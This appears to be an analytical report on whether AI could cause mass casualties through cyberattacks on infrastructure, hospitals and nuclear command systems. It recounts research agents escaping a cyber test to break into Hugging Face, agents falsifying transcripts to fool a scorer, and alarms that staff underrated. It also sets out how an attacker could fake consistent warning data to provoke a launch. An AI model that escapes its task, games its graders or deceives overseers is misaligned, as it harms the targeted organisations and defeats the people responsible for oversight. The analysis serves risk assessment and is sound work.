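The start date for Hugging Face is when OpenAI says the production systems were compromised. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and begins on July 9. Using that date would add two days to each figure in the first two rows. The date of AISI's disclosure is from *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

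Hugging Face responded fairly well, given that much of the attack took place over a weekend. It spotted the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI to go through the attackers' logs in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Fast AI therefore helps defenders too, at least when a company has a suitable model available and knows how to use it.

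OpenAI was slower. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find the connection until three days later, after a separate alert about activity on its own systems.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized. OpenAI's technical report says that agents in an earlier training run had reached the internet by May 26, and that an internal team saw disallowed access around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they took it offline and made changes. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet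 again the next day.

After an alarm, somebody still has to understand what it means and be willing to interrupt work because of it. In June, the people who saw the alarm underestimated the problem. AISI acted much faster once it knew, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert, but its agents had by then been active for three days.

OpenAI needed nine days from July 20 to find and shut down all the models, even though they were on computers it controlled and it met no reported resistance. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating, and by July 23 it had reports that all work using that family of research models had shut down. On July 29 it found one more version still running and shut it down.

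The agents' records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined to try to fool the scoring system. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

These delays matter in any scenario where people have only hours to step in. The table probably understates them, since it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and they might never have learned of it without the search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted. METR has collected 44 cases in which the big AI companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges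 independent root-cause investigations*.

### Servers and motives

None of the published accounts reports any physical effect. The agents obtained passwords, source code and rows of data, and took control of computers. The accounts mention no industrial equipment, and the closest thing to it is AISI's second network, which is a simulation. Other attacks have hit real industrial systems, but people carried out most of them.

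The agents also showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI thinks its agents were trying to complete their task. AISI cannot yet say when, or how fully, its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

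This separates the cases from the strong claim about mass casualties, but it is not entirely reassuring about the agents' restraint. Agents joined the Hugging Face attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task, and a difficult test was enough to lead to a break-in at a real company. The agents could pass without hurting anyone, however, so the incidents don't show whether they would have stopped if the shortest way to a good score had been a dangerous attack on a chemical plant.

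In later ExploitGym tests, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These safeguards offer less protection inside AI companies than in ChatGPT, since company researchers work with the most capable models before anyone else and sometimes remove the safeguards on purpose to find out what the models can do.

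## How much physical harm have computer attacks caused?

Human attackers have caused more physical harm than the AI agents of 2026. Since about 2009, they have wrecked centrifuges, cut off electricity and stopped a power plant's turbine. Nobody has shown that an attack on industrial equipment killed anyone. The best evidence of deaths comes from hospitals, where criminals locked the computers and doctors had to work without them.

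### Between the office and the valve

Operational technology often works through programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers that open valves and start pumps. A fault in these controllers can make a tank overflow, whereas a fault in an office network, which carries email, payroll and files, can make a company lose its records.

The security company TXOne Networks traced 96% of the industrial incidents of 2025 to compromised office systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Careful owners separate their office and industrial networks so that breaking into one does not give access to the other. Small utilities often fail to do this, which the security company Tenable blames on tight budgets and a lack of specialist staff, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026).

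An attacker who reaches a plant's controllers can easily send commands, but still has to understand the plant, because a command that ruins one machine may do nothing to another. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that so few intrusions do any damage because most attackers lack this engineering knowledge.

Dangerous industrial plants also have safety systems that work independently of the main controls and shut the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high. Some protection is purely mechanical and has no network connection, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure overcomes a spring.

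Workers on site can also limit the harm from an attack. In July 2026 attackers hit the controls of the waterworks in Braham, Minnesota. Before they got an automatic alert, workers noticed that the well feeding the town's water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower was full and usually holds about two days of drinking water, so nobody went without, and the workers had plenty of time to restart the plant without having to outwit the attackers.

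Staff who rely on their screens are easier to fool. Help Net Security reports that the FBI found altered readings on operators' displays after attacks on American facilities by a group believed to have links to Iran. To guard against false readings, staff need to check equipment such as tanks in person and know how to run the plant by hand.

### Centrifuges, blackouts and a stopped turbine

Computer attacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells security products, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The best-known cases and some of the latest are below.

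| Target | When | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | 2009–2010 | Destroyed centrifuges |
| Three power companies, Ukraine | December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Transmission substation, Kyiv | December 2016 | Part of the city lost power for about an hour |
| Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia | 2017 | The safety system shut the plant down |
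| Wind farms, solar farms and heat plants, Poland | December 2025 | A turbine stopped at one plant; customers kept their heat and power |
| Food producer, Israel | Reported in 2026 | Destroyed refrigeration compressors |
| More than 30 water utilities, Minnesota | July 2026 | Brief stoppages; water stayed safe |
| About 700 supermarkets, France | Reported in October 2026 | Disrupted refrigeration |

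Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, remains the clearest case of destruction by a computer attack. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, knew the plant in great detail and reportedly practiced on real centrifuges. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

After a computer attack caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A year later, the attackers used more automated software but caused a shorter blackout. The security company Dragos concluded that in the second attack they had tried to do longer-lasting damage to the equipment and failed.

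The Saudi case is the most worrying, because the attackers got into the independent safety system, which is supposed to work when everything else has failed. They made a mistake that caused the system to shut the plant down, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. Disabling a safety system could cause an explosion only if something else also went wrong at the plant while the protection was off.

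On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network and held privileged accounts, but security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to run it.

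The attackers got further at a smaller heat plant that serves 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that they stopped a steam turbine and the treatment of water for the plant's own use. The operators reacted quickly, and no home lost its heating. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it, long after the staff had fixed the physical problem.

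The attack on the Israeli food producer did more damage than most. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the refrigeration system, and the company that handled the response blames a group directed by the Iranian state. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) describes a much wider attack in France on the same kind of equipment. Shops lose money when food spoils, but they can throw it away instead of selling it.

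### Deaths in hospitals

Ransomware locks an organization's files until the organization pays. In a hospital, it can kill patients by cutting staff off from records, scans and test results, even if it doesn't affect any medical machines.

*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly serves people over 65. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38% among patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began.

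A more detailed earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients discharged in the five weeks before. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked, and subtracted the difference they found there.

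The extra risk of dying in hospital was 0.77 percentage points, a relative rise of 20.7%. If the attacks had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time. When the researchers compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 attacks that visibly delayed care or sent ambulances elsewhere, it was between 1.28 and 1.87 points. These results support a real effect, but the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or the wider 30-day measure may have hidden a small effect.

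Computer attacks have caused little physical harm. According to an estimate quoted in ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, 74 ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, an average of less than one per attack. The true number of deaths is probably higher because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance, but the attacks were spread over six years.

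Individual deaths are much harder to prove. On June 3, 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in southeast London, and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the trust that runs King's College Hospital later linked one unexpected death to the attack. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed such a link. In an earlier American case, described by SecureWorld (2024), a family sued a hospital over a baby's death during a cyberattack. The hospital denied responsibility and settled.

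### What made Texas and Bhopal lethal

Disasters not caused by hackers give some idea of how bad an attack could be. In February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants in Texas, and about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths, about two thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths in Texas with the number expected for that time of year and estimated the death toll at about 700.

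These figures give a crude death rate for a long blackout in severe cold:

4,500,000 ÷ 246 ≈ 18,300 customers per death (official count)

4,500,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 6,400 customers per death (excess deaths)

If the attack in Poland had shut down the larger heat plant for several days, the same death rates would imply roughly 27 to 78 deaths among its half a million customers. A blackout would have to affect 1.3 to 3.7 million customers to cause 200 deaths. These rates are probably too high for a blackout alone, since some of the Texans died on icy roads. The rates would also vary with how well homes hold heat.

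An attacker could wait for cold weather, but keeping the power off would be harder. In Texas the cold had disabled the fuel supply and the power stations themselves, so nobody could simply turn them back on. Computer attacks have mostly left equipment intact, which is why the Ukrainian blackouts ended within hours. Remote commands can destroy heavy machinery, and researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used them to wreck a large diesel generator in a 2007 test. But to cause a blackout like the one in Texas, an attacker would have to do that kind of damage across a whole region faster than repair crews could work around it.

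A chemical release can kill many people much faster. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient of pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, and some estimates that include deaths in later years exceed 15,000. The plant stored a large quantity of the chemical next to crowded housing. Most people were asleep and got no useful warning, and several safety systems were out of service or too small for the release.

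Where a chemical store already sits next to a town, an attacker with remote access would only have to cause a release, which could kill more than a few hundred people in a single night. But neglect had already disabled much of Bhopal's protection. At a well-run plant, an attacker would have to defeat working safety systems, including mechanical ones that no computer controls. The Saudi attack shows that attackers can sometimes reach safety systems connected to a network. Keeping smaller stocks of toxic chemicals is a better defense than any software because it limits how much even a superintelligence could release.

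### Too difficult, or held back?

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war and technology, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (a 2012 article and later a book) that code can't hurt anyone directly. It carries no explosive, so it can only release a danger that the target already contains, such as the pressure in a boiler or the speed of a train. He could point out at the time that no cyberattack had ever killed anyone. If he is right, the death toll is low because killing people through computers is difficult.

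A less comforting explanation is that the most capable attackers have chosen not to try. States may fear retaliation, or may be saving their access for a war. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got into energy and water networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. TechTarget reports that the security company Dragos has found several groups studying how to disrupt physical processes, and thinks their superiors are telling them to prepare to act. Criminals may hold back because hurting innocent people is bad for business, according to Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington in the same article.

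These explanations are easiest to tell apart in cases where the attackers clearly wanted to cause damage. In Poland, attackers tried to destroy systems at a heat plant in midwinter and failed. In Saudi Arabia, attackers reached the safety system but gave themselves away. The security company Darktrace examined sabotage software written for Israeli water plants. A programming error made the software delete itself before it did anything, and the part meant to cause damage was unfinished. Kaspersky's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, call many recent industrial attacks "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

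Russia's war in Ukraine is even stronger evidence that it is difficult to cause physical harm with computer attacks. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukrainian power stations since 2022, so it is clearly willing to damage the grid. It would have had little reason to use so many missiles if it could have kept the power off with computer attacks.

Caracas lost power during the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the blackout can't show how much a highly capable state can do with computers alone. President Trump credited the blackout to American "expertise", and former officials and experts saw signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* points to photographs and videos of physical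 damage at three or more substations, and RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that nobody outside government knows what the American cyber forces did.

The determined attempts failed because causing physical harm through computers is difficult, and there were probably so few of them because attackers held back. A superintelligence might not hold back, since it has no country that could be bombed in retaliation and no reputation among criminals to protect. It would be most likely to overcome the difficulties that came from a lack of engineering knowledge. Physical buffers would remain, such as a water tower that holds two days' supply.

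### A water company in Monterrey

AI has already supplied a little of this knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude recognized, without being told, that one computer connected to the plant's operational side and might be an important target. According to Help Net Security, the attacker had been looking only for data until then. Claude then helped the attacker try to get in, but the attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the operational systems.

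Help Net Security overstates the case when it concludes that the model supplied exactly the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. The model worked out which computer leads to the pumps, but knowing how to hurt anyone with them takes much more knowledge. Dragos also found that the models had produced no new industrial attack techniques, although they had greatly sped up the use of known ones.

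The closest to a direct test of the rest is AISI's simulation of a network with industrial controls, which Mythos Preview completed in some attempts. But the simulation has no on-site staff who might notice something wrong, and it cannot measure deaths.

### Many plants at once

All the failures so far involved human attackers with limited time. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI removes this limit. They think an autonomous weapon that plans and carries out entire cyber operations could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

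They expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small country might even want one that retaliates automatically if its leaders are dead. A killer robot that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but escaped software can copy itself to computers around the world, and defenders can't be sure they have won until they find every copy.

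Dubber and Lazar also respond to the objection that AI agents are too fragile. They argue that computer networks follow strict rules, which makes them easier for software to handle than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage even though they could not adapt. Dubber and Lazar also argue that defenders might not notice such large programs moving around, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection. They doubt that a ban would work, because governments could not check each other's compliance.

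Dubber and Lazar make a fairly good case for wide reach, and it has become stronger since they wrote it. About 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face without being told to. The case for mass deaths is much weaker. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent, and that the final stage, in which the attacker achieves the intended effect, is the weakest. They give no estimate of deaths. Their one worked example ends with an AI deleting a country's voter records, and the programs of 2017 are evidence of financial damage.

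For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That category includes biological weapons, and a loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The answers therefore can't show how likely the experts think a cyberattack is to kill large numbers of people.

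Water plants differ, so each copy of an agent would also have to learn its own plant, although thousands of copies could do so at the same time. Attackers have already hit many sites at once. In July 2026 they struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that nine in Michigan were also hit. Global News' *Cyberattacks on water systems are growing in the U.S* (2026) reported that at least seven states were investigating attacks. Officials in Minnesota and Michigan reported no harm to public health. Every town had its own workers, who could switch to manual operation without waiting for help from other towns.

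Simultaneous attacks are more dangerous when the victims depend on the same help, as hospitals do. McGlave and colleagues found that neighboring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom an attacked hospital could not treat, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. If an attack hit every hospital in a region, no neighboring hospital could take in the emergency patients.

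The largest attack in that study affected 22 hospitals. Suppose an attack hit enough hospitals to affect a hypothetical 100,000 Medicare patients who had already been admitted. An extra risk of 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points would mean about 770 to 1,200 additional deaths in hospital, before counting the effect of losing help from neighboring hospitals. Some of those patients might have died within weeks anyway, and hospitals that had practiced working on paper would do better. The attacker would not need to know about turbines or chemicals, but would have to get into hundreds of separately run hospitals before the first alarms led the others to disconnect.

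## Could network access set off nuclear or other existing weapons?

An attacker who targets a hospital or a waterworks has to find a way to make it dangerous, but weapons are dangerous already, and some can kill within minutes of launch.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. American bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, and weapons of that size now count as "low-yield", according to Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and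 the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take less than 15.

More people would die after the explosions. Some climate scientists calculate that smoke from 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities could cut American and Chinese corn and wheat harvests by 20 to 40% for five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Other scientists dispute these models, and RAND's researchers doubted that even a full nuclear war would cause extinction. But such a war would certainly cause mass casualties, so the open question is whether a system with network access could cause a launch.

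### From the satellite to the key

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communication links, weapons and people a government uses to order a nuclear strike and to prevent one it has not ordered. The details vary by country. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons only at sea.

For American land-based missiles, the process starts with satellites that detect the heat of an enemy launch and radars that pick up the missiles later in their flight. Officers compare the two and tell the government how confident they are that the attack is real. The president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, may then have ten minutes or less to consult advisers and decide. He proves his identity with a code, and the military sends the launch crews a coded order. Two-officer crews in underground launch centers check the order against their own codes. Both officers must act together to launch,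 and normally a crew in another center must do the same.

A superintelligence could try to fire the weapons itself, or it could feed false information to the people who decide whether to fire them. It could also wait for governments to give AI a role in that decision.

### Firing without an order

To fire the missiles itself, a superintelligence would have to forge a valid order or bypass the crews altogether. The launch equipment is not on the public internet, and part of the American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Persuasion would help much less than it does in fraud, because crews check orders by comparing codes, and even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would fail with the wrong code. Corrupting the crews would mean winning over several people at different sites, all of whom the military screens for reliability, and getting them to act at the same moment.

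Maas and colleagues report growing concern among experts that cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear command systems or even lead to an unauthorized launch. When they wrote, they knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI in offensive cyber weapons. AI agents have since broken into several real organizations, but these had ordinary systems connected to the internet, so the break-ins are weak evidence about whether an agent could cross into an isolated military network.

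Modernizing weapons systems could make them easier or harder to set off through a network. New equipment replaces parts that technicians can barely maintain, but it also adds software and digital connections to defend. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, so any confidence that they are properly isolated depends partly on trusting the governments that own them.

Faults in such systems are more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one. In October 2010 an equipment failure at a base in Wyoming disrupted communication between the launch crews and 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, and no missile came any closer to launching. A superintelligence that only damaged these systems would probably get a similar result. Direct launch therefore looks like the hardest of the three routes, although nobody can reliably estimate its probability from outside.

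But a government that loses contact with its missiles in a crisis may think an attack has begun and consider a launch of its own, using valid codes and its own crews.

### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

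In June 1980, screens at American command posts again showed incoming missiles, first 2 and then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors showed no attack. The false warning recurred three days later, and engineers then traced it to a faulty 46-cent chip, which had been putting twos in place of zeros in the messages NORAD sent to the other posts.

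In the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, a new satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of a launch and reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

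All three alarms ended peacefully, but three is a small sample. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of a launch (an invented figure), all three would still have ended peacefully about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). None happened during an open confrontation, when officers would have found an attack easier to believe.

### When the error is deliberate

Both American errors entered the system between the sensors and the screens, so officers could discover them by checking the sensors directly. Petrov could not do that, but he could wait for data from a second kind of sensor, and he sensibly asked whether the attack was plausible. A superintelligence would presumably know all this. It would try to make the satellite data, the radar data and the number of missiles consistent with the same plausible attack, rather than send random twos.

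Faking both satellite and radar data would be much harder than faking what appears on one screen, because the sensors use different physics and send their data from different places. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of faking the satellite data and a 10% chance of faking the radar data. If the two are independent, its chance of faking both is 1%. But if one AI program combines all the data and officers see only its summary, the attacker needs to corrupt only that program. If it has a 10% chance of doing that, its overall chance is back to 10%. An AI system that makes warning data easier to read could therefore also make the warning easier to fake. Officers would need access to the original data, and enough time and training to use it.

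An attacker might also start a war without tampering with the sensors. Maas and colleagues describe "catalytic escalation", in which a third party's actions trigger a nuclear war between two states. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution notes that the victim might not be able to tell whether the interference was accidental or ordered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to realize that the agents were its own.

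Leaders of a country with missile submarines at sea do not have to decide within minutes. They can wait to see whether any warheads land, because the submarines would survive to retaliate. A leader who understands this has little reason to launch because of a warning on a screen, though some may fear losing their land-based missiles or being killed before they can give an order.

Deceiving people with launch authority is a more plausible route than launching weapons directly, because those people would supply the codes and turn the keys themselves. However, they would have to believe the deception. An attacker would have a better chance during a real crisis, but might have to wait years for one.

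### Machines that advise

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch its missiles when it built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Once switched on in a crisis, the system would launch the missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin.

Maas and colleagues found few states interested in handing launch decisions to AI. Some American commentators have called for a US version of Dead Hand, but senior defense officials have insisted on keeping a human in the loop. Militaries are much more interested in using AI in supporting roles. According to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could automate data collection and speed up data processing and sharing. In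 February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both China and the United States were integrating AI further into nuclear and related systems.

An AI that only gives advice could still push leaders towards war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each of the three models played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

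At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The percentages below are shares of each model's games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

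GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games but did not choose it in either. The simulation included random accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and these turned GPT-5.2's serious escalations into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The rules explain at least part of this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. The game also gave one of the leaders a high tolerance for risk, and no human players took part for comparison. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence.

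A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalating a crisis, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time and nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

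Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. At 2% per turn, a model would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), but GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its games. The rest of the gap may come from the rules, the deadlines or pressure from an escalating opponent. Real crises also have opponents and deadlines, so a model's restraint when answering single questions is weak evidence that it would show restraint in a real crisis.

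The models' advice on the benchmark was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. There were no expert answers to compare with, however, and human advisers might also disagree.

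Neither study gave a model access to real weapons. Their results suggest that governments could create a nuclear risk by trusting AI advice too much, even if the AI has no hostile plan. A hostile superintelligence that already advised a government would be in a strong position because it would not need to break into anything or forge any codes. But gaining that much trust would take years and depend on politics.

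### Promises about human control

Governments have mostly responded with promises. France, Britain and the United States committed to human control in 2022. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that an American official later asked China and Russia for similar statements. On November 16, 2024, President Biden and China's leader Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a commitment in some form, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions.

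The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warnings and advice that inform it. A government could fully keep its promise while AI wrote everything its leader read before deciding. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials who worked on arms control, discuss the agreement as only a starting point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. War on the Rocks proposed going further by setting a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and testing whole systems against it, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. Such a limit would at least cover the supporting software, but it would be hard to test against a clever attacker, who would look for cases the testers missed.

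The principle survived the change of American president, but it has not become a treaty. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September 2026 meeting between Xi and President Trump. The Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American government announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification.

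Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of automation. As of September, neither government had officially endorsed these proposals.

In November Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. New START, the last treaty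 limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

These promises may discourage governments from automating a launch, but they would not stop a superintelligence. Protection against one comes from the equipment and procedures, which the promises can influence only if governments act on them.

### Millions of drones

Drones are much less destructive than nuclear weapons, but they are also much less carefully guarded and far more numerous than experts expected. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that the world's militaries would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. This greatly weakens Maas and colleagues' argument that limited production would make it hard to kill very large numbers of people with drones.

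Governments don't publish how many of their drones a distant network could control, but the number is surely a small fraction of the total. A typical small attack drone is kept in a box most of the time. Before it can kill anyone, a soldier has to unpack it, attach a battery and an explosive, and put it somewhere it can take off. A pilot a few kilometers away then usually steers it by radio or through a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind it. A drone steered by cable may have no internet connection.

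Larger drones can take instructions by satellite from another continent, but people at an airfield still fuel them, load their missiles and usually handle the takeoff. Each might carry only a few missiles, so an attacker that seized one in flight would soon run out and need a ground crew to reload it.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, took hours to carry out but about 18 months to prepare. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in trucks and had the trucks driven close to the bases, where the roofs opened by remote control. Israel's reported killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 also required physical preparation. The operator of the machine gun was more than 1,000 miles away and used AI to correct for the signal delay, but someone first had to bring the gun to the roadside.

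Military cloud systems mostly handle information. The US Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Ukraine's Delta system gives commanders a shared map of troops and targets. An intruder in such a system could steal plans, disrupt orders or mislead the people who choose targets, but could not physically attach a warhead to a drone. Losing the network can also ground drones. When the Starlink satellite service failed for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Ukrainian units lost some of the connections they used to fly them.

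### How many people could seized weapons kill?

The number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones are armed, ready to fly and open to remote command at the moment of the attack. Suppose an army owns 100,000 attack drones and an intruder can launch 1% of them. If 30% of those reach a person and each kills one, then

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 1 = 300 deaths

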